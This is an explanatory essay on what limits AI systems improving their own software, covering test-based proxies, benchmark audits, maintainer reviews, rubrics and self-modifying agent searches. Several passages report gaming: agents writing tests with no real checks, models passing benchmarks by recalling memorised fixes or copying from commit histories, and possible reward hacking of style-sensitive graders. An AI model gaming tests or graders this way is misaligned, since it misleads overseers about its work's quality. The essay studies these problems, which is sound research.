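# What limits AI systems in developing their own software: measuring better code, choosing architecture and handling edge cases

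## What does it mean for AI to develop its own software, and how far has it gone?

An AI system develops its own software when it writes, tests and revises the programs it runs on, or the programs its makers use to train the next model. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then does the same work better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it has not reached that point, that reaching it is not inevitable, and that AI already writes most of the company's code.

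A large language model such as Claude takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, does this for it. The scaffold sends the model its instructions (the prompt), scans the output for a request to use a tool, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue. The model and scaffold together make an agent. A coding agent reads, writes and runs code over many steps.

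### One turn of the loop

In an invented example, with invented numbers, a coding agent has three tools that let it open a file, edit a file and run a project's tests. Its developers give it the source code of its own scaffold, along with the logs of some bug reports it failed to fix, and ask it to improve the scaffold.

The agent first proposes a change. In the logs, it often used up its allowed steps opening one file after another to find a single function, so it suggests a tool that takes a word and returns every file and line containing it. It then implements the tool with perhaps forty lines of search code and one more sentence in the prompt, describing the tool to the model. The evaluation runs the old and new scaffolds on the same 50 bug reports. The old one fixes 20 and the new one fixes 26, so the change stays. If the count had fallen, the developers, or a program acting for them,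 would have gone back to the old code.

The last step is to build on the changes that were kept. The next turn starts from the agent that has the search tool. Because the agent's own scaffold is a collection of files, the agent can now find its way around that code in fewer steps when it looks for the next thing to change. This step distinguishes the process from ordinary tuning, because one improvement can reduce the work needed for later ones.

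People can take over any of these steps, and at present they usually make the first and last decisions. According to Anthropic, its engineers set the goal but no longer need to specify the method, and Claude's judgement about which goals are worth choosing still has large gaps.

### Changing the scaffold and training new weights

We can write the agent as a pair, A = (w, s), where w is the weights and s is the scaffold. The search tool changed (w, s) to (w, s′). The developers kept it because Û(w, s′) > Û(w, s), where Û is the share of the 50 bug reports that the agent fixed. Û is an estimate of U, which is how well the agent will do on all the work people will give it. The developers care about U, but nobody can observe it directly.

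Training a new model changes the other half of the pair, from (w, s) to (w′, s). An agent can edit a scaffold as it would edit any program, but nobody adds a skill to a model by typing new weights. To get better weights, an agent has to write something that shapes the training run, such as the training code, the training data or the tests that decide when training has gone well. A new scaffold takes an afternoon of trials, and a developer can undo it by restoring the old files, whereas a training run for a leading model occupies a large share of a data centre for weeks or months. The two halves also depend on each other. With w fixed, a better scaffold can only draw out what the model is able to do, and a tool that made up for a weakness in the old weights may be useless with the new ones.

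Anthropic runs a small version of the loop on the training side. With each model release, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparisons between models and with the human are more reliable. Evaluation is also about as easy here as it ever gets, because it only requires timing the code and running a fixed list of checks.

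### From proof to testing

The idea of AI developing its own software is much older than current AI systems. The article *RSI Is the New AGI* traces it to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people could, and those machines would in turn be better at designing. He called the result an intelligence explosion, but left open how such a machine would determine whether a new design was better than the old one.

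Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, gave a strict answer in 2003 with a theoretical design that he called the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine runs a program p and, alongside it, a search through mathematical proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its surroundings, its own code and a utility u, the total reward that it can expect from now on. The search looks for a proof of one kind of statement:

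u(switch to p′ now) > u(keep p and go on searching)

When the search finds such a proof, the machine replaces p with p′. The right-hand side includes the chance of finding something better later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available move given the axioms. The rewrite may replace the proof search itself.

The guarantee is only as good as the axioms. The design also has a limit that Schmidhuber took from Gödel's theorem, which is that some rewrites would help but cannot be proved to help within the system, so the machine must pass them over. Practical software presents a more basic difficulty. To prove that the file-search tool helps, someone would have to derive what a model with billions of weights will do with a new tool, on bug reports that nobody has written yet. No one knows how to state that theorem, let alone prove it, but trying the tool on 50 bug reports takes an afternoon.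 Present-day self-modifying agents therefore test their rewrites. This gives them less certainty, because a test covers only the cases that someone ran, rather than every case that the axioms describe, as a proof would.

### Tests, pull requests, benchmarks and time horizons

A test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. A test for the search tool might create a folder with three files, put the word "login" in one of them, run the search and check that it returns only that file. A collection of tests is called a test suite. Large projects run their test suites automatically on every proposed change.

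Such a proposal is usually a pull request, which lists the lines the author wants to add and remove and explains why. The project's maintainers read it, ask for corrections, and either merge it into the shared codebase or reject it. Google calls its equivalent a changelist. The difference between written and merged code matters because a coding agent can produce any amount of code that no maintainer would accept.

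A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, the model gets a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and its change succeeds if it fixes the issue and passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, within two years models went from low single digits to saturating the benchmark, meaning that their scores came too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones.

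Time horizons get around saturation by putting tasks of very different length on one scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long skilled people need for each task in a set, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results, roughly

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, according to Anthropic, which puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, close to the longest horizon its tasks can measure. These are hours of human work, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't measure how long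 the agent runs. A model also fails about half the tasks at its 50% horizon, which is tolerable where a test catches the failures but much less so elsewhere.

### How much of the work AI does now

Benchmarks measure what a model can do on set tasks, but not how much of a company's real work it does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out this gap in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and propose other indicators, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. For now, most public figures on how much work AI does come from the companies themselves.

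As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The figure is conservative because the attribution misses some of Claude's lines, and the remainder includes files generated by other programs rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

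Google has published similar figures. The AI-generated share of its new code was 25% in 2024, 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Pichai, the chief executive, describing that 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The figure doesn't measure how much AI-generated code the engineers changed or rejected before giving that approval.

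By October 2026 Pichai had stopped giving a percentage for AI-written code, arguing that AI now touches nearly every line Google ships, so the share no longer means much. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports that he instead cited two changes in the four weeks after Google's engineers began using Argon, its newest AI coding system. Engineers submitted 30% more changelists, and rollbacks, in which they reverse a submitted change, fell by a third. If Pichai meant the number of rollbacks, the rate per changelist fell by nearly half. Rollbacks come closer to measuring quality than a count of lines does, because a rollback means that somebody found the change bad enough to remove. But four weeks is a short time for hidden defects to surface, and as Mint notes, a before-and-after comparison cannot establish how much of the gain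 AI caused.

Anthropic's most quoted number shows the same weakness even more clearly. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. A programmer who replaces 400 tangled lines with 50 clear ones has usually improved the program, but adds little to the count. The count also rises when an agent makes a program worse by writing a second file-search function because it overlooked the first. The same inflation is visible outside the AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a roughly fourteenfold increase in the rate that improvements in software did not match.

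Some of Anthropic's evidence does describe results. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a human four years. The drop in errors is persuasive evidence, but the number of fixes alone would not be. The job also had a built-in measure of success, because servers count their errors.

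In September 2026 the company tried to count work instead of lines. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced several indicators, and one of them, the R&D Automation Index, produced the headline that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. The word has a narrow sense here. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

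| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Performs large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what to do, builds, tests and deploys the solution | Nothing |

Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about two-thirds or slightly more was at AL3, where a person directs Claude closely. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

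The index is better than counting lines of code, but it measures who does the work, not how good the work is. If the quarter of the work that Claude leads is routine, it may account for less than a quarter of the progress, and people may still be making most of the choices that matter. Anthropic derived the levels from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

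All of these numbers come from companies that sell the systems. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account, as quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". The main outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It put the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

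So AI does a large and growing part of the work, but the counts don't show whether the resulting software is better or how far the loop could run with less human help. Three difficulties affect both questions, and it is still unclear whether they limit AI permanently, limit it for now or only make the work more expensive. The first is measurement. The loop keeps whatever raises the score, but a score on 50 bug reports is only a proxy for the quality people want. The second is software architecture, the division of a program into parts and the interfaces between them. The effects of a design decision, such as whether every tool reads files for itself or all of them use one shared index, may appear only months later, when the decision is hard to change. The third is edge cases, the rare or extreme inputs that the main path of the code does not handle. For example, a search tool that works in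 all 50 test projects may run forever in a folder that contains a link back to itself.

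## Why do passing tests not show that code is better?

A test suite only samples what a program does, because each test covers a single input. The search tool from the earlier example accepts any word and any folder, but its tests try only a handful of each. If they pass, the tool works on that handful, and its developers still have to guess how it does on everything else. The tests also don't measure qualities other than behaviour, such as whether the next programmer can follow the code.

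Here are two versions of the tool's central line, in Python. Both hand the work to grep, a standard search program.

```python
# Version 1
subprocess.run(["grep", "-rnF", "-e", word, folder])

# Version 2
subprocess.run("grep -rn " + word + " " + folder, shell=True)
```

Both versions find "login" in the right file, so both pass the test. In version 1, grep receives the word as a separate item and treats every character in it as plain text. Version 2 pastes the word into a command line that the operating system's shell then runs. If the word contains a semicolon, the shell runs whatever follows it as a second command, which could delete the folder. A test with a semicolon in the search word would expose this flaw, but the existing test only searches for "login".

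Two patches can differ in quality but produce the same output on every input, so no test will show the difference. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a real case. FrontierCode is a coding benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. One of its tasks asks for a function called LOG_WARNING() that every warning in a C++ program should go through, including all the lines of a multi-line warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code that sent the first line through the function and the other lines straight to the program's standard error stream. LOG_WARNING() currently writes to that same stream, so users see no difference. But if a developer later redirects LOG_WARNING() to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. Under the benchmark's criteria for this task, this flaw alone is enough to reject the patch.

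Better code behaves correctly, but it is also readable, secure, fast, easy to change later and consistent with the rest of the codebase. Agents can do well on tests and still do badly on these other qualities. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) tested 23 combinations of model and set-up on tasks designed to reveal whether an edit keeps a codebase maintainable. In one published example, 17 of the 23 submitted the version that is hard to maintain, though a single example doesn't establish a general rate.

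Tests could check speed but usually don't. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 merged fixes in which coding agents claimed to have fixed a performance problem. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence that the code had become faster. Tests that only check outputs naturally behave this way, since making a function faster should not change its outputs. Only one in nine agent fixes included a performance test.

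Agents increasingly write the tests as well. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) used the form of the code to classify 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files. They found that 80.2% had weak explicit checks of the result or none. A test without an explicit check can still fail if the program crashes, but a suite of these tests can pass on a program that returns wrong answers.

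### Several qualities and one score

A loop that keeps or drops changes automatically needs a rule for ranking any two versions, and in practice this usually means a single number. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers on training models with rewards, describes the step as mapping correctness, efficiency, security and readability into one scalar signal. The simplest way is a weighted sum,

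V = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

where each q is a quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and each w is how much that quality counts.

Which of two correct patches is better can depend on how much speed and ease of change matter. In an invented example, patch A scores 0.9 for speed but 0.4 for ease of change, because its fast code is hard to follow. Patch B scores 0.5 for speed and 0.9 for ease of change. If speed has a weight of 0.8 and ease of change 0.2, A wins by 0.80 to 0.58. With the weights swapped, B wins by 0.82 to 0.50. The first weighting might suit a calculation that runs a billion times a day and rarely changes, and the second a library that a hundred engineers edit every week. Choosing the weights requires knowing what the software is for, and that information often isn't in the code.

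A developer could avoid weights by accepting only changes that make nothing worse, but that rule cannot rank A against B, and it rejects many useful changes that give up a little of one quality for a lot of another. A weighted sum allows such trade-offs, but it also lets a gain in speed offset a security hole. Human reviewers judge these trade-offs case by case, so asking them is one way to find out how much the tests miss.

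### How maintainers judged patches that passed

The most direct comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for unfair tests. METR had four active maintainers of projects in the set, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, review 296 AI-written pull requests on 95 issues. The pull requests came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

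The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state when each issue was open. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason when they requested changes.

Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the automated grader and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the grader, and used the 31 failures to check this assumption. Those patches covered 27 issues, and the grader had failed a valid patch on only one issue.

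Before any adjustment, the grader's pass rate was on average 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate. That overstates the problem, because reviewers also reject good human work. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written patches that the three projects had in fact merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

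adjusted rate = raw rate / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning its patches were accepted half as often as human patches already known to be good enough. The grader's scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass it. After the adjustment, the average gap between the grader's scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

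The two averages give a rough estimate of the results for a typical batch. Let g be the grader's pass rate and m the raw acceptance rate, both in percent. Then g − m = 34.9 and g − m/0.68 = 24.2, so m ≈ 23 and g ≈ 58. Out of 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23. The adjustment, dividing by 0.68, raises the 23 to about 33, which still leaves around 25 of the 58 passing patches rejected. METR describes this as roughly half.

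The 68% figure is based on 47 patches, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Repeating the calculation across that range gives an average gap of about 16 to 30 points, so there is still a gap, but the standard error understates the uncertainty about its size.

The division also assumes that the maintainers' strictness reduced acceptances of human and AI patches by the same proportion. Many of the rejected human patches were close to acceptable, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR reran the comparison and counted every patch that met this looser standard as a success, the models' scores were again about half of their grader scores, so objections to minor details don't explain the gap.

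The maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue or had bugs, broke other code, or was low quality, for instance verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, so the objections were not all about style, and some patches that passed the tests didn't work correctly.

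The reasons maintainers rejected patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional errors among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

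The choice of judge also changes the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. On these tasks, METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes when the grader decides what counts as success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers do. SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, so both figures involve extrapolation, and METR trusts the direction of the difference more than its size. The gap in acceptance rates varied by project, from 18.3 percentage points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer came from pytest, so it's unclear whether the gap there reflects the project's standards or that person's.

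### Whether the gap is closing

METR does not treat the result as showing a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the complaints about quality. The review conditions were also artificial, since the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. However, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

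The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so chance could produce a difference of that size. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the difference was reversed. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks the gap may not last, because with capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears. That is plausible, but it assumes that acceptance by maintainers improves along with other capabilities, and the trend data are too uncertain to show whether it does.

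The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025. A commenter in *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that the data stop just before a jump in quality that many programmers noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models.

The nearest substitute is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks from projects they maintain and specified what a patch would need before they would merge it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates, because a solution that misses any essential requirement gets zero and the others get partial or full marks for quality. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions, and probably more, therefore met all the essential requirements. The tasks are also much harder than METR's,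 where the human fixes averaged about 17 changed lines. Because of these differences, we can't use the scores to tell whether the 24-point gap has narrowed, but they show that the strongest models of late 2026 still often fall short of what maintainers ask for.

They also show how much a comparison between models depends on the grading criteria. Opus 5.5 led Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on the previous version of the benchmark, and it leads by 19 on the new one, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria.

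A maintainer's approval is also only a proxy for code quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by coding agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human merges in the same projects. When they were merged, the pull requests that later needed fixes looked nearly the same as the rest. Treating all agents as one group can mislead, though. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked merged changes from a pool of 37,623 pull requests for 90 days each and found that, on several measures of quality, agents differed more from one another than from people.

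### Tests that reject correct code

Automated graders also sometimes reject correct code. SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request in which a human developer fixed the issue. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, while others pass before the fix and should still pass after it. Because the developer wrote them to check one particular solution, they can depend on details of it that aren't in the bug report.

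OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task is to make the pylint project's diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so the tests crash before they start if a correct solution calls the function anything else.

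In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. For example, a task from the sympy mathematics library describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the described bug still fails. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because models were failing them. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the true number may be higher because the audit left out the other 362. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure further improvement.

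Flaws like these do the most damage when models are strong. Let t be the share of solutions that are really correct, β the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and α the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The score is then

s = t(1 − β) + (1 − t)α

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 10% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's solutions are correct, the score is 50%, which happens to be right, and one in ten of the reported failures is really a correct solution. If 95% are correct, the score is 86%, and about two-thirds of the reported failures are correct solutions. With the same error rates, most of the apparent room for improvement is now grading error. An agent that revises its code to remove those false failures would be learning to guess what the test's author had in mind.

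This also helps reconcile the audit with METR's finding that the grader rejected valid patches on only one issue in 27. METR's check was small and not random, and it drew on several weaker models, whose rejected patches are more often actually wrong. If the grader rejected more good patches than METR assumed, maintainers would have accepted some of them, and the 24-point gap would shrink.

A strong model can also pass a flawed test because it has memorized details of the solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project the task was based on. OpenAI checked three models for this kind of memorization, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and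 all three could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

That recommendation lasted about five months. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a benchmark with harder tasks, clearer requirements, and tests that people had checked for relevance and consistency. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

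An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth. A commenter in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, independently audited the full benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of it unsolvable, which is a narrower definition of broken.

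SWE-bench Pro had both kinds of error. OpenAI found strict tests, vague prompts and misleading prompts, as well as tests that covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%.

If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 72.6%. The top score is 80.3%, so at least 7.7 points came from tasks OpenAI considers broken, or at least 14.4 by the engineers' count. Some of those passes may be valid solutions to tasks that were unfair but still possible. Others may come from weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after it caught models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI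 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It also noted that such flaws are now easier to find because AI agents can inspect tests, prompts and failed attempts in bulk. The agents' count of 200, against the engineers' 249, suggests that agents can do much of this work, though they miss more of the tests that are too lenient. Missing those is worse for a self-improving system, because they let bad changes through and later changes build on them.

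### Code metrics, reward models and rubrics

The easiest addition to tests is to measure the code without running it. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares human and AI pull requests by line count and average cyclomatic complexity, which it uses as signs of maintainability. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent routes through a function, roughly the number of branches plus one. Both measures are fast and give the same answer every time, and a sudden jump in either is worth investigating.

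But these measures can miss differences in quality. The two ways of printing a long warning in the FrontierCode example have almost the same length and the same complexity, because neither adds a branch. The averages can also improve without the code getting better. A function with eight branches has a complexity of 9. Splitting it into four functions with two branches each lowers the average to 3, even if a reader now has to jump between four places to follow one calculation. And a single snapshot cannot show how a codebase decays over many changes, which is a matter of software architecture.

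A learned reward model is a neural network that reads a patch, or the whole record of an agent's work, and predicts how good it is. Unlike tests, it can score one passing patch above another. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model with 30 billion weights, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. Using it to train a coding agent raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the agent solved by 3 percentage points, compared with training on feedback from tests alone.

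That is a real gain, but SWE-bench Verified decides success by running tests, so the result doesn't show that the agent's code became easier to read or change. In the same work, two reward models could be almost equally good at picking the best of several patches and still give very different results in training. One likely reason is that picking a winner only requires scoring the best patch highest, while training uses the scores of all the attempts, so mistakes about mediocre patches matter too. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that graders that don't run the code sometimes respond to surface features such as style instead of whether the code works. An agent trained against such a grader could learn to write code that merely looks good, which is a form of reward hacking. Language models used to judge an agent's own changes are vulnerable to this too.

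Rubrics are meant to capture the reviewer's judgement directly. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a grader checks one by one. In FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues divide the criteria into blockers, which a patch must satisfy to score anything, and softer ones that add to its score. This solves the problem of a weighted sum in which speed can make up for a security hole. Some criteria run ordinary tests or limit which files a patch may touch, and a language model checks the softer ones, such as whether the code is readable. Another check requires the agent's own tests to fail on the unfixed code, which would catch many of the empty tests that Banik and colleagues describe. To avoid cases like get_annotation, a language model can also adjust the tests to the names that the agent chose, though this adds another possible source of grading errors.

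Writing such rubrics is slow. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the first version. Each rubric author had to try to get a bad solution past the rubric, then write a valid but unusual solution and see whether the rubric wrongly failed it. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores ranked them correctly. Lu and colleagues say this reduced errors by 81%, but they describe the figure once as fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro and once as fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't easily check the claim, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in its benchmark catalogue, rates it "Not enough info".

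An agent can write rubrics much faster. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), an agent writes a new rubric for each issue. Each criterion has a rule in plain language, the part of the code it applies to and a weight. The criteria the paper lists cover which files to change, what kind of edit to make, and whether the agent fixing the issue works in a sensible order and stays within its step budget. These may well help an agent finish the task, but none of them covers whether the result is secure or easy to read. The agent setting the weights is also still guessing what the software is for.

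Even a careful human rubric covers only what its author thought of, and accepted human code is not a reliable standard either. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution that Cognition and its maintainers produced differed from the code the project had merged, often because their reviews found subtle edge cases in the original. In one task, an AI agent auditing the benchmark found a security vulnerability in the project's own fix, and Cognition reported it to the maintainer.

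## How do self-improving coding agents decide which changes to keep?

In the search-tool example, the developers compared one new scaffold with one old scaffold and kept the better one. A system that runs on its own for days produces dozens of candidates, so it needs a rule for choosing which to build on. The simplest rule is to keep the agent with the highest score and delete the rest. A search that follows this rule gets stuck easily, because some good designs take two changes, and the first one alone makes the agent worse. For example, a notebook in which the agent records its failed attempts uses up steps and lowers the score until a later change makes the agent read the notebook before it starts.

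### Keeping an archive instead of a winner

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this trap by keeping many agents at once. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents it as an attempt to build Schmidhuber's Gödel machine in practice, with benchmark results where the original design had proofs. One round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A higher benchmark score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, but weaker agents stay available.
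2. The parent edits a copy of its own source code, which produces a child. The model's weights stay the same.
3. The child attempts benchmark tasks, starting with a small batch that exposes badly broken agents before the system pays for more.
4. The system adds a working child to the archive with its score, and discards the others.

Over many rounds, the archive becomes a family tree of agents. An agent with the unread notebook can stay in the archive with a mediocre score until the system happens to pick it as a parent and a descendant adds the missing change.

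The agent can rewrite its own tools, prompts and control logic, but not the code that maintains the archive and picks the parents. Letting the agent change that code was left for future work, so people still write the rule for what counts as progress.

A parent's own score is also an indirect guide to how good its descendants will be, which is what matters for the search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that scores whole lineages. It is named after the biologist Julian Huxley and his notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Its measure, clade-level metaproductivity, estimates an agent's ability to produce good agents.

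In a simplified example with invented numbers, agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks, and its two children solve 27 and 28. Agent B solves only 26, but its children solve 31 and 33. A scores higher than B individually, but B's lineage solves 90 of 150 tasks in total compared with 85 for A's, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. The drawback is that a new agent has no descendants yet, so the system has to produce and test some to measure its lineage's performance.

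The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests some agents more than others, using a method called Thompson sampling. For each agent, the system draws a random value from the range of success rates that fit the results so far, then spends the next run on the agent with the highest draw. Agents with few results still get tested sometimes because their ranges are wide, but agents with many poor results almost never do.

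### The price of a score, and how far luck can raise it

Testing 20 candidates on 60 tasks each takes 1,200 runs, and in each run an agent works through a codebase for many steps. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, broke down the costs on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Generating a new candidate with a model cost 12 cents. Running that candidate on 50 exercises cost $6 and took 2.6 hours of processor time, so testing was about 98% of the dollar cost. They put the cost of such a search on SWE-bench at more than $22,000.

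Running fewer tasks saves money but makes the scores noisier. If an agent's true pass rate is p, its score on N independent tasks has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For a true pass rate of 60% and 60 tasks, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points. Suppose the system produces 20 candidates, each exactly as good as the starting agent. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate will score about 60 + 1.87 × 6.3 ≈ 72%. The system would record a gain of 12 points and build on that candidate, although nothing has improved. If the candidate were run again, it would most likely score near 60%.

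Using four times as many tasks halves the standard error, and the best of the 20 then scores about 66% on average. But the search now needs 4,800 runs and still shows a false gain of six points.

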